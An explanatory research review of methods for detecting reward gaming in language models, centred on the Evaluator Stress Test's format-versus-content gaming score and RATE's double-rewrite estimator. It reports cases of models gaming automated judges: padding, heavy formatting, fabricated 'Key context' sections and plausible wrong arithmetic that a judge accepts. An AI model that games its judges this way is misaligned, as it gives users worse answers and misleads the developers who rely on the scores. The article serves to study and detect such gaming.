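# Detecting reward gaming by perturbing language model responses

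## How models come to game their judges

Developers of large language models use automated judges to train and rank their models. A judge is anything that scores a response without a person reading it. A model trained on these scores can learn to raise them without giving better answers, which is usually called reward gaming. In one family of detection methods, an evaluator perturbs a response in a controlled way that should not matter and checks whether the judge's score changes. These methods don't require access to the model's internals. Once calibrated, they also need few new human ratings, which is much of their appeal because judges are meant to replace those expensive ratings.

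### What a judge is

The easiest judge to set up is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supported using such judges to evaluate chatbots. It found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to return a single number for a prompt and a response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. If the reward model gives the two responses the numbers r₁ and r₂, its estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first is

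P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of two points therefore means a probability of about 0.88 that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward model still scores each response by itself, as *JudgeBench* (2024) points out, whereas prompted judges often see two responses side by side.

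A verifier checks whether an answer passes a fixed test. It is usually a program that runs code against unit tests or compares a final number with the known solution. When an answer can't be checked by rule, developers often have a language model compare it with a reference. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this arrangement in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* because models in training learn to exploit it.

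Developers use the scores from all of these as a proxy for true quality, which in practice means careful human preference or real success at the task.

### What the score does in training and ranking

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to a large set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. The divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

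Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. A judge can still affect training if it replaces a person in choosing the better response in each pair. The language model then learns the judge's biases along with its correct judgements.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The reward is typically binary, as in *ReSyn* (2026), where a solution earns 1 if the verifier judges it correct and 0 otherwise. A common training algorithm in this setting, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and reinforces each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. When a question is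 hard and most honest attempts fail, GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce a single bad answer that the judge wrongly accepts.

Judges also rank finished models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a benchmark that uses 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. GPT-4 compares each model's output with that of a fixed baseline. The ranking involves no training, but a developer who keeps whichever version ranks highest is still selecting for the judge's approval.

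### Reward gaming

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) defines reward gaming as a systematic rise in the expected value of J(y), the judge's score of a response y, without a corresponding rise in the expected value of H(y), the response's true quality. Every judge makes mistakes, so the definition uses expected values to exclude a single lucky misgrading. A model games its judge when its output shifts towards responses that the judge overrates, whether or not the model intends this.

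The same behaviour is called reward hacking, proxy gaming, evaluator gaming, evaluation gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation, with small differences of emphasis. Reward tampering is a narrower term, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reserves for an agent that interferes with the process computing the reward, for instance by altering the code. The paper uses reward gaming for an agent that exploits a reward function that is wrong in places. It also reproduces an early example of gaming from Atari games, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept getting higher scores from that model while its actual game score plummeted.

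Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows the same divergence in language models under controlled conditions. Wang trained small models on grade-school arithmetic problems, using another language model as the judge. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. After a 1.5-billion-parameter model had trained for 150 steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted had risen from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct had gone from 61% to 59%. When Wang repeated the recipe with correct labels as the reward, the same model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the model could have improved but did not when trained on the judge's reward. A still smaller model showed no detectable gain from correct labels either, so the comparison is much less informative for that model. The accepted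 errors look plausible. In one solution, every step is right until the model adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second does twice as much of what the owner wanted. Counting two of the three rooms happens to be safe in this case, which shows how hard it is to tell by inspection whether a proxy is unhackable.

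When an agent can act at random, a proxy is unhackable across all the agent's possible policies (ways of behaving) only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this makes the definition too restrictive to separate good proxies from bad ones. The objection is fair, because practically every usable judge fails the standard, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The result does explain why so much effort has gone into catching gaming as it happens. Skalse's condition also concerns only cases where true reward falls, while the working definition of Akter and colleagues includes cases where the score rises and quality stays the same.

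The most common form of reward gaming in text is padding. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute it to surface traits that often accompany good answers. Human raters tend to favour longer responses because length suggests thoroughness. The reward model picks up this association, and the language model learns that it can raise its score more easily by padding an answer than by improving it. Flattery and heavy formatting can spread in the same way. Programmatic verifiers avoid some of these problems but are narrow. One that checks only the final answer will reward a correct guess with invented reasoning as readily as a derivation.

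### A jump to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (April 2026) describes a case of a model gaming its judge that Jinyan Su found by accident. Su was studying how to teach models when to decline a question, and ran sixteen training runs, one for each combination of four open models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o judged the answers, using the reference answers and a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for its SimpleQA benchmark. A grade of "correct" earned a reward of 1, and any other grade earned 0. Su also tracked the model's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, which GPT-4o graded too.

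Judged accuracy stayed flat for about 400 steps. Within a few hundred more, it rose from roughly 5% to 95% on SimpleQA and from roughly 30% to 95% on HotpotQA. None of the other fifteen runs showed a similar jump. SimpleQA tests whether a model knows particular facts, and a small model could hardly have learned that many of them from a different set of questions.

Su used a crude but effective check of whether each response contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge passed 47 responses (31.3%), but only ten responses (6.7%) contained the reference. Forty of the 47 passes did not contain it. Before this training, the same model had eight passes and twelve matches, so the match detected no improvement. Su does not explain why the judge's pass rate on this sample is so far below the 95% on the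 training curve, but the sample alone is enough to show that the judge and the match disagree. The judge was not merely erratic, since its pass rate stayed between 32% and 34% over five regradings of the same responses.

The answers had changed in appearance, growing longer and acquiring headers, bold type, bullet points and labelled blocks such as "Key context" and "Final Answer". On HotpotQA, 55% of the responses included a "Key context" section, whose contents Su describes as fabricated, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

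To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to responses from several models without changing the answers, then sent them back to the judge. Models that had not gamed anything gained between 7 and 13 percentage points. The gamed run lost 4 points on HotpotQA, which fits Su's reading that it had already gained all it could from the judge's preference for structure, but its 10-point gain on SimpleQA fits less well. The contrast was sharper when GPT-5 did the rewriting, with the ordinary models gaining 12 to 17 points and the gamed run losing 1 to 5. But a stronger rewriter might also have added correct facts, and Su reports no separate check for that. The test is good evidence that layout sways this judge, but weaker evidence of how much. Su did not try the more direct experiment of stripping the formatting from the gamed responses.

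Su has since switched to a five-line prompt that has the judge check only whether the predicted answer and the reference mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem recur in many further runs. It is hard to say how much the new prompt helped, because the old one had failed in only one run of sixteen. Lyu and colleagues offer a likely reason why gaming appears in some runs and not others. In their experiments, the flaw a model exploited first was one it already produced fairly often and the judge often accepted. A model gets no reward from a weakness in the judge, however large, if its responses never trigger it.

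### The idea behind perturbation

Su could compare responses with reference answers. Summaries and advice usually have no reference answer, but perturbation offers a way to detect gaming without one. If a score collapses when something irrelevant changes, the score depended on it. For example, a judge of factual accuracy should give the same score to the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia whether it appears in a bulleted list or a plain sentence.

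Akter and colleagues based their Evaluator Stress Test (EST) on this principle, which they compare to testing agents trained in simulators. If an agent's high reward disappears when the simulated physics change slightly, the agent was probably exploiting a bug. For language models, EST makes copies of a response, changing the layout in some and the wording or substance in others. A gaming score, G, measures how much of the judge's reaction is due to layout.

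The inference holds only if the altered feature is irrelevant to true quality and nothing else changes with it. Even then, a steady score does not rule out gaming, because some gaming does not depend on the altered feature. The sum that came to 31 in Wang's experiment, for example, would be just as wrong, and perhaps just as convincing, in any layout. Gaming that keeps its score in this way is a stable exploit.

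### How to grade a detector

Researchers use a few standard measures to report the mistakes a gaming detector makes. Suppose people have read 100 responses and found that 20 were gamed. A detector flags 25 responses, including 15 of those 20.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of gamed responses that the detector caught: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean responses that it flagged by mistake: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
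- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.67. A detector that flagged all 100 responses would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.33.

Precision depends heavily on how common gaming is. If only 5 of the 100 responses were gamed, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would raise about four correct flags and twelve wrong ones, so its precision would drop to roughly 24%. Precision measured on a test set with many gamed responses can therefore overstate how precise the detector will be when most responses are honest.

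False positive rates also vary widely between detectors. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used six off-the-shelf language models to detect gaming in about 5,000 responses and transcripts. At the same cut-off, the share of clean responses wrongly flagged ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%, depending on the model. Raising the cut-off would reduce false positives, but it would usually also mean missing more gamed responses.

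## A score for how much a response owes to its format

The Evaluator Stress Test (EST) compares how far a judge's score drops when a response's layout changes with how far it drops when the wording changes. Akter and colleagues use a gaming score, G, to measure layout's share of the total drop, and flag the response when layout accounts for most of it. Their full detection system also tracks how closely the judge's scores agree with people's and whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound, but only EST perturbs the response.

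### How to compute G

The calculation starts from a response y and the score s(y) that the judge gave it.

1. Make five format perturbations of y. These turn paragraphs into bullets, remove headers or otherwise change the markdown (the plain-text codes for headings, lists and bold type). They keep the length within 5% of the original, so that the judge is not simply reacting to a longer or shorter answer.
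2. Make five content perturbations, which paraphrase the response or extract its key information but keep its layout.
3. Run an automatic validity check that each copy still means the same as the original.
4. Have the judge score all ten copies.
5. Average the scores of the format perturbations and subtract the result from s(y). This gives the format sensitivity, Δfmt. Do the same with the content perturbations to get the content sensitivity, Δcnt.
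6. Divide the format sensitivity by the sum of the two.

In symbols:

Δfmt = s(y) − average of s(y_fmt)

Δcnt = s(y) − average of s(y_cnt)

G(y) = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

y_fmt stands for a format perturbation of y and y_cnt for a content perturbation. The last term, ε, is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when neither kind of perturbation changes the score. A positive sensitivity means that the original scored higher than its perturbed copies did on average.

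Suppose a judge gives a response 8.0. The five reformatted copies get 7.5, 7.7, 7.6, 7.9 and 7.8, which average 7.7, so the format sensitivity is 0.3. The five reworded copies average 7.9, so the content sensitivity is 0.1. G is then 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

Akter and colleagues flag a response when G exceeds a threshold, τ. They set τ to 0.6 to maximize F1 on examples that people had labelled as gamed or clean. When both sensitivities are positive, a G above 0.6 means the format sensitivity is more than 1.5 times the content sensitivity. The example above would therefore count as gamed.

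Because G is a ratio, it comes out the same whether the judge marks out of 10 or out of 100, so a single threshold can work for several judges. But G discards the size of the effect. Sensitivities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.75, although a difference of three thousandths of a point is too small to act on.

### The paper's two examples

Akter and colleagues illustrate the method with two responses that the judge rated almost equally. One is a clear and concise summary, which the judge gave 8.1 out of 10 and human raters gave 7.9. Its format sensitivity is 0.08 and its content sensitivity is 0.15. Leaving out ε,

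G = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.15) ≈ 0.35,

which is well below the threshold.

The other response is repetitive but full of bullets and headers. The judge gave it 8.2 and the raters only 5.1. Its format sensitivity is 0.31 and its content sensitivity is −0.12, so

G = 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12) ≈ 1.63.

This is far above 0.6, and the flag matches the human raters' judgment. But the value should be impossible, because Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1. Their table lists the two sensitivities but not G, so the value does not appear in the paper. The vertical axis of their plot of G against response length runs from 0 to 1, which suggests that they clipped or rescaled the ratio, but they describe no such step.

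The table also omits the scale of the sensitivities, which affects what the flagged example can prove. If they are in the same points as the scores, reformatting took 0.31 off a score that was 3.1 points too high, and layout would explain only a tenth of the gap between the judge and the raters. If they are on a scale from 0 to 1, the same 0.31 would account for the whole gap, although G would still be 1.63.

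### When the ratio misbehaves

G stays between 0 and 1 only if the two sensitivities have the same sign. In the flagged example, the content sensitivity is negative because the paraphrases scored higher than the original. This shrinks the denominator and pushes G above 1. That alone is harmless, since the rule flags everything above 0.6.

The problem arises when the negative term outweighs the positive one. With the content sensitivity still at −0.12, a format sensitivity of 0.13 gives a denominator of 0.01 and a G of 13. A format sensitivity of 0.11 gives a denominator of −0.01 and a G of −11. The rule therefore flags the first response but not the second, although the two are nearly identical. The constant ε does not prevent this, because adding a small positive number to a negative denominator moves it closer to zero.

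Negative content sensitivities may not be rare, because language models tend to tidy whatever they rewrite. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how reward models react to particular attributes of a text by having GPT-4o rewrite it. One test changed whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. One review was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. If EST had used that rewrite as a content perturbation, it would have recorded a sensitivity of −2.0 that had nothing to do with content.

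A different error occurs when both sensitivities are negative. Values of −0.30 and −0.10 give a G of 0.75, which is over the threshold. But the reformatted copies scored higher than the original, so the original's layout had lowered its score and there was no inflation to detect.

Epidemiologists use a ratio of the same form, and it has the same problems. To estimate what share of an exposure's effect on health passes through an intermediate factor, they often divide the part that passes through it by the total effect. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* reviewed 174 studies and found that 65 of them reported this "proportion mediated". According to *manymome*, which describes a software package for such analyses, the proportion is unstable unless the sample is large, and it has no interpretation when some effects are positive and others negative. The package therefore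 computes it only when all the signs agree. If the same rule applied to G, the paper's own example of gaming would get no score.

### A difference or a clipped ratio

The simplest repair is to replace the ratio with a weighted difference:

D = Δfmt − 1.5 × Δcnt

If the sum of the sensitivities is positive, D is above zero exactly when G is above 0.6 (again ignoring ε). If the sum is negative, the two rules always disagree, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. D has no denominator, so small changes in the sensitivities produce only small changes in D.

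Health economists face the same choice when they compare a treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit. They can divide one by the other, or put a price on each unit of benefit and subtract the cost, which gives the "net benefit". According to *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, one advantage of net benefit is that it still ranks options properly when the effect is zero or changes sign.

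The other option is a clipped ratio, which sets any negative sensitivity to zero before dividing. This works better than clipping G to the range from 0 to 1, which would turn 1.63 into 1 and −11 into 0, so near-identical responses could still get very different scores. The table compares the three scores on the paper's two examples and on the invented values used above.

| Case | Δfmt | Δcnt | G | Ratio with negatives set to zero | D |
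|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise summary | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.145 |
| Bulleted response | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Invented: sum just above zero | 0.13 | −0.12 | 13 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Invented: sum just below zero | 0.11 | −0.12 | −11 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Invented: both negative | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Invented: both tiny | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0015 |

Both repairs treat the near-identical responses alike and avoid flagging the response whose layout lowered its score. The clipped ratio is still 1 whenever the content sensitivity is zero or negative, however small the format sensitivity. D shows that the effect in the last row is tiny, and a minimum value for D would keep it from being flagged. That minimum would be in the judge's own points, so it would have to be set separately for each judge.

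Standardising can restore some of that convenience. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that tests reward models with pairs of texts differing in formatting, length, confidence and other traits. The library reports each bias as Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation. Because this does not divide by content sensitivity, the result does not become huge when content sensitivity is near zero. A standard deviation needs more than a handful of scores, though, so this method suits a batch better than a single response.

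Developers should report both format and content sensitivity alongside whichever summary they pick. *Economic evaluation*, a guide to cost-effectiveness studies, advises readers to look at a graph of costs against effects, because a negative ratio does not show which of its terms is negative. Similarly, a plot of format against content sensitivity would distinguish a response whose score falls when its bullets are removed from one whose score rises.

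### Adding formatting and taking it away

EST defines format sensitivity as the score of the original response minus the score of its altered copies. A positive value means that the response lost points when its layout changed, as expected if the layout had inflated the score.

Akter and colleagues trained models to write summaries, using GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as fixed judges. Scores rose by 0.23 on average when they turned paragraphs into bullets and added headers, and fell by 0.08 when they paraphrased. Under their own definition, the format sensitivity is therefore −0.23 and the content sensitivity is 0.08, which means the responses had less formatting than the judges would have rewarded. This is the opposite of format exploitation, which is how they interpret the results.

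The discrepancy does not show up in G, because reversing both signs leaves the ratio unchanged. With the signs as defined, G is −0.23 / (−0.23 + 0.08), or about 1.53, and with both signs reversed it is 0.23 / (0.23 − 0.08), which is the same. G therefore cannot be used to distinguish a response that depends on its bullets from one that would do better with more of them. D can, since it is −0.35 in one case and 0.35 in the other. The flagged example also has one positive and one negative value, so its signs may be reversed too, but the paper does not settle the question.

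Whether a test adds or removes an attribute would matter even if the signs were consistent. Reber and colleagues distinguish an attribute's effect on responses that have it, measured by removing it, from its effect on responses that lack it, measured by adding it. These effects can differ substantially for the same reward model, and the researchers see no reason to expect them to match. To detect gaming, a developer needs to know how many points a response would lose without its formatting, whereas adding bullets to plain paragraphs mainly reveals the judge's preferences.

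Su's experiment with added headers and bullets illustrates the risk. On HotpotQA, the gamed model lost points and the ordinary models gained them, so a test that only adds formatting would have flagged the models that had not gamed anything.

Some of EST's format perturbations add structure, such as turning paragraphs into bullets, and others remove it, such as deleting headers, so their effects can cancel out in an average. For example, if a judge gives 0.3 points for visible structure, and a partly formatted response has three copies with less structure and two with more, three scores fall by 0.3 and two rise by 0.3. The format sensitivity is then only 0.06, even though every change in layout moved the score by 0.3. It would be cleaner to remove only formatting that the response already has, and to report the effect of adding formatting separately.

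### What paraphrases measure

Akter and colleagues define content sensitivity as the expected change in score when the content's quality changes but the format doesn't. But they measure it with paraphrases and extracts that must preserve the meaning. A good paraphrase has roughly the same quality as the original, so the change in its score shows how the judge responds to wording rather than quality.

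Extracting the key information is a partial exception, because leaving material out can make an answer worse. But the validity check requires the original and the copy to imply each other, so an extract that drops anything substantial should fail.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for language model judges in which a reliable judge should give a paraphrase the same score as the original. By that standard, high content sensitivity is a fault in the judge, whereas in EST it counts in the response's favour because it lowers G.

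As a result, a better judge can produce a false alarm where a worse one does not. If a judge ignores wording completely and very slightly prefers bullets, its content sensitivity is zero, so even a format sensitivity of 0.02 makes G close to 1. If an erratic judge lowers a bulleted response's score by 0.31 when the layout changes and by another 0.31 when the wording changes, G is 0.5 and the response passes.

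Measurements by Dev and colleagues suggest that the false alarm is a practical concern. They tested four judges on several benchmarks, and on most of them the judges did worst when only the spacing or indentation had changed. Paraphrases generally caused less trouble, although on a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6, one judge kept its original score for only 40% of them. If judges usually react more to layout than to wording, G will tend to be high even for text that no one has optimised against the judge. The evidence is thin, with ten texts per test on those benchmarks, and the researchers recorded how often a score was wrong but not which way it moved.

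The ratio also counts some gaming as content sensitivity. Akter and colleagues found that trained models made their answers 40% longer without adding information, and used hedging phrases such as "It's worth noting". Their format perturbations barely change length, so they cannot remove this padding. An extract or a tighter paraphrase can remove both the padding and the hedges. If the score then drops, the drop counts as content sensitivity and makes the response look more legitimate.

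A measure closer to the definition would make the content worse on purpose. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a tool for auditing judges. Each perturbation is paired with a prediction that the verdict should either stay the same or move in a stated direction. Changes to format, tone and length should not affect the verdict. To test sensitivity to content, the tool inserts a factual error or an unsupported claim, weakens a part of the answer that met a requirement, or cuts off the end. A score based on substance should fall sharply after these changes. If a response's score barely moves when a key fact is made false but drops when its bullet points are removed, that is much stronger evidence of gaming than any paraphrase could provide.

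One drawback of deliberate damage is that weak judges often miss it. With grade-school maths problems, Gemma 3 4B judged about 90% of the undamaged answers correctly but noticed only 9% to 10% of the damaged ones. With such a judge, a content sensitivity near zero would mainly reflect missed damage and be of little use for assessing the response. Damage is also harder to standardise than harmless changes. When Hassell and colleagues switched the model that wrote the perturbations, the rate at which judges detected damage changed by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the rate at which harmless changes altered a verdict. Anyone using damaging perturbations for EST would also have to choose a new threshold, since 0.6 was the best value for paraphrases.

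EST's content perturbations still seem to help. Removing them from the full detection system lowered its F1 from 0.734 to 0.717, while removing the format perturbations lowered it to 0.696. The paraphrases may give a rough measure of how much the judge reacts to any rewriting.

### One response and a whole checkpoint

A single value of G describes how one judge reacted to one text. If the sensitivities have sensible signs and sizes, a high value is evidence that the score depends on layout, but not that the response is bad, since EST does not measure true quality. The 5.1 in the flagged example came from human raters. A judge that adds 0.3 points for bullets will show the same format sensitivity on a useful recipe and a list of empty slogans.

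A single response also can't show that training caused the dependence, because it can't show a trend. The averages are rough because they come from only five copies of each kind, and Akter and colleagues give no margin of error for their two examples.

A batch of responses from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training, supports firmer conclusions than a single response. At each checkpoint, Akter and colleagues' procedure for correcting gaming during training scores a sample of responses with the detector and intervenes if more than 10% are over the threshold. It can cut the scores of flagged responses by 20%, vary the judge or drop the flagged examples from training. Counting flags is sensible because an extreme value such as 13 or −11 can change the count by only one.

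The 10% limit leaves little margin for false positives. At the paper's reported false positive rate of 6.2%, a sample of 100 entirely honest responses would exceed the limit about 5% of the time. Akter and colleagues also describe an adaptive threshold for new settings without labelled examples, which flags responses whose G values exceed the 90th percentile of recent values. By construction, this rule will flag about 10% of responses even in a run without any gaming, which is right at the limit for intervening.

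Averaging G over a batch is riskier than counting flags. For example, a batch might contain nine copies of the concise summary, with a G of 0.35 each, and one response with sensitivities of 0.11 and −0.12, whose G is −11. The average G is about −0.79, which is meaningless. Averaging the sensitivities first and dividing once gives 0.40, which fairly describes a mostly unremarkable batch.

The same gap appears in real data. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* estimates the proportion mediated for one liver enzyme at 38%, with a 95% interval from −66% to 77%, but dividing the study's two point estimates gives about 174%. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* dealt with unstable ratios by averaging the numerator and the denominator separately and then taking a single ratio. Doing this for a checkpoint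 would make G more stable, but the average could hide a few heavily gamed responses, so the count of flags is still worth keeping.

The most informative comparison is between checkpoints. If the judge is frozen and the prompts and perturbations stay the same, a steady rise in average format sensitivity must come from the model's responses. A developer could then see the model moving towards formats that the judge overrates, even if the judge was biased towards them from the start. Akter and colleagues report the 0.23-point reaction to added formatting only for trained models. Without the same figure from before training, we can't tell how much of that reaction the training produced.

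## Making a change that alters only one thing

If a response scores lower after its bullets are turned into paragraphs, the bullets explain the drop only if nothing else changed. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it rarely changes just one thing. The two main remedies are to rewrite each response twice, so that the unwanted changes cancel out on average, or to check each rewrite and discard the ones that went wrong.

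### What else changes in a rewrite

Some side effects come from the rewriting model's own tendencies. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever its instructions. Reber and colleagues told it to make chatbot replies more positive and change nothing else. In one reply, the chatbot had asked the user to clarify the term "task rabbit", and GPT-4o replaced that reply with an explanation of the service of that name.

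Other side effects come from the edit itself. When GPT-4o rewrote a film review to start with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". The reverse rewrite restored "My" but kept "ex-girlfriend". Changing the layout carries the same risk. Bullets leave less room for words such as "because" and "although", so a bulleted copy may lose some of the reasoning that connected the sentences.

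*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, because it bundles the intended change with incidental changes of wording. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers given by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing a sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. Without this second experiment, a researcher might have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

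Even with careful instructions, a model can change more than it was asked to. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, told a model to reword passages while keeping every factual claim and qualification. A review of 24 rewrites found possible shifts in meaning in 20 of them, not counting a shift that Kaliutau had planted on purpose. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit a document and then undo the edit. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 out of 100 for recovering the original, and GPT-4o scored 45.6. The documents were long and the edits were demanding, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense, so models should do better with a short response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect counterfactual texts intractable and uses model rewrites as approximations.

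Side effects do the most harm when they are consistent. If a rewriter sometimes improves a text and sometimes damages it, averaging over many texts shrinks the errors. But a rewriter that always tidies raises the score of every copy, and averaging five copies, as EST does, doesn't remove that gain.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to remove this consistent error. They first define what a perfect measurement would give. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be a response with some attribute, such as bullets, and Y(0) the same response without it, identical in every other respect. The average treatment effect is

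ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where R is the reward model's score and E is the average over prompts and responses. Only one of the two versions exists in the data, so the evaluator has to estimate the other. The paper compares three ways to do this.

- The naive estimator uses no rewrites. It takes the average score of responses that have the attribute and subtracts the average score of those that don't. If the bulleted responses in a dataset also happen to be better researched, the bullets get the credit.
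- The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with a copy in which the attribute has the opposite value. Both texts now cover the same material, but only one of them has been through the rewriter.
- The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE itself, reverses the attribute, reverses it back and compares the two rewrites with each other. The original's score drops out.

For a response y that has the attribute, write Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that removes it and Re(y, 1) for one that adds it. Then

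single-rewrite difference = R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double-rewrite difference = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a response without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. RATE still subtracts the score of the copy without the attribute from the score of the copy with it. It then averages these differences within each group and weights the two groups by size.

The misspelled film review started with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite changed that opening but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, kept the typos corrected, and also scored −5.6.

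Single: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Double: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points, but two rewrites correctly show no effect. The girlfriend review had no added typos, and its three versions scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1. Its single-rewrite difference was 0 and its double-rewrite difference was −0.1, so a second rewrite can add a little noise when there is no bias to remove.

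### The two assumptions

The first rewrite's side effects, such as corrected typos, remain after the second rewrite. Both copies therefore share them, and subtracting one copy's score from the other's removes their influence on average, if two assumptions hold.

To state them, Reber and colleagues divide a response's features into the target attribute W, the features Z that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and the features ξ that it may change, such as spelling. The first assumption is that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether the model adds the attribute or removes it, the new ξ must follow the same probability distribution. The second assumption is that side effects contribute a separate amount to the reward:

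R = R_WZ(X, W, Z) + R_ξ(X, ξ).

Under these assumptions, the expected differences for a response with the attribute are

single: effect of W + [R_ξ of the original − average R_ξ after rewriting]

double: effect of W + [average R_ξ after rewriting − average R_ξ after rewriting].

The bracket in the second line is zero. In the misspelled review, the bracket in the first line is −2.0. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is then unbiased and that its typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. They offer the theorem as proof that the method can work, but they don't claim it shows that real rewriters meet its conditions.

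Both assumptions can fail. The first implies that a text rewritten twice looks, on average, like a text rewritten once. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, however, damage built up with repeated rewriting. GPT-4o scored 45.6 after one round of editing and reversal, and 29.6 after two. Side effects can also depend on the direction of the change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, none of which was in the original. If lengthening adds facts and shortening removes them, the estimate still includes the value of those facts, however many times the model rewrites the text.

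The second assumption fails when the attribute's effect on the judge's score depends on the side effects. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for bullets in a tidy response and nothing for bullets in a messy one. The true effect on a messy response is zero, but both rewrites are tidy, so RATE would measure 0.3.

### How RATE performed

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators on modified data for which they knew roughly the correct answer. In the typo experiment, they misspelled words only in film reviews that started with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

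A second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose score should not depend on a review's length. The researchers varied the sample from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed a great deal. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift. In a third experiment, they measured how much helpfulness raised the scores of a real reward model, ArmoRM, as they varied how often helpful answers were also complex. The naive estimate rose, while both rewrite estimates stayed fairly steady, the double-rewrite one more so.

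These results are strong evidence against the naive estimator. The main evidence for a second rewrite is the typo experiment, the only one in which a single rewrite went badly wrong. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever direction it rewrites in, so that experiment also satisfies the first assumption almost by design.

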